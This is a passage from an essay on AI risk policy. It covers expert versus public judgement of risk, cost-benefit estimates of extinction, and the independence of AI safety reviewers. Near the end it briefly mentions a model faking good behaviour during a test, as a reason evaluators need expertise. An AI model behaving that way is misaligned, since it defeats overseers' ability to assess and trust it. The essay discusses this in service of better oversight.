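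### Can a body be too well insulated?

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concludes that sensible policy will follow statistical evidence, "not ordinary people". Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that disputes about risk are also disputes about how people want to live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They want procedures that are rational but still respond to the public and respect people's different outlooks. Viscusi and Gayer collect examples of government policies that reflect the same psychological biases ordinary people have, along with political biases.

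Kuran and Sunstein had partly answered this in 1999. They wanted their committee to consider people's values, and they wanted the White House office that reviews regulations to make sure major risks got attention and to stop small ones from using up the budget. Regulators partly protected from public opinion could act on a danger the public was ignoring.

Love Canal is a hard case for Kuran and Sunstein, who suggest that a risk committee might have kept the Superfund small. If Fjelland is right, the insulated experts in the health department overlooked the old stream beds, and Lois Gibbs, a frightened resident with a map, found them. Kuran and Sunstein's proposed website would have done better here than their committee, because Gibbs could have posted her evidence beside the department's.

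There are no statistics on human extinction, so an institution that accepted only statistical evidence as a basis for policy would ignore the danger from AI whether or not it was real. But if it accepted any plausible story, it would have no way to reject a false alarm. Institutions would be more useful if they could examine claims about how AI systems behave and had to explain publicly why they dismissed a claim.

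### What is it worth to prevent extinction?

Cost-benefit analysis works best for accidents that happen often enough for their frequency to be estimated. Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when a catastrophe's damage has no clear upper limit and its probability is very uncertain, the small chance of the worst outcome can dominate the calculation.

Estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain that a government could use them to defend almost any AI policy. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would count as a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a sceptical estimate of the chance of extinction by AI, 0.38 per cent. By a rough calculation, a law that halved this chance would be worth about $6.5 trillion, even ignoring everyone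 abroad and all future generations. But Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a forecaster could overstate the chance of rare disasters ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. If the superforecasters had done so, the same law would be worth about $650 million.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner offered a partial solution in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He suggested working backwards from what a government already spends to the probability that would justify it. On the figures above, a government that refused to spend $34 billion to remove the danger entirely would be acting as if the chance of extinction were below one in 100,000. This method doesn't reveal the true probability, but politicians who dismiss the danger would have to state how sure they are, and those who want to halt AI development would have to say how much danger a halt would remove.

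### The same experts in every room

These bodies share people, which makes them less independent as checks on one another than they appear. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The report's contributors include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors, and Patricia Paskov, then at Oxford, who now directs standards at the auditing institute AVERI. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Emily Bender's complaint that journalists listen to too narrow a range of experts would apply here too.

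None of this means that these people are wrong or dishonest. But if a report, an audit and a Senate witness all reflect one group's judgement, a listener who counts them as three pieces of evidence makes the same mistake as a listener in an informational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein anticipated this problem in a footnote, where they wrote that scientists who review a popular claim may be afraid to question it, and that experts with models can be more overconfident than laypeople when events are hard to predict. They recommended keeping reviewers anonymous and choosing people whom other scientists respect for their integrity.

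The usual defence of drawing reviewers from AI labs and safety organisations is that few other people have the skills. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand, for example, how a model might fake good behaviour during a test, and most people who know this have worked at a lab or a safety organisation. Excluding them would leave reviewers who were independent but easy to fool. A review body could keep these specialists, appoint a few qualified people who have publicly doubted the danger, let each side publish its dissent, and disclose who has worked for whom. If the doubters and the worried specialists agreed on a finding, the public would have a better reason to believe it than if one more person from the same circle had endorsed it.
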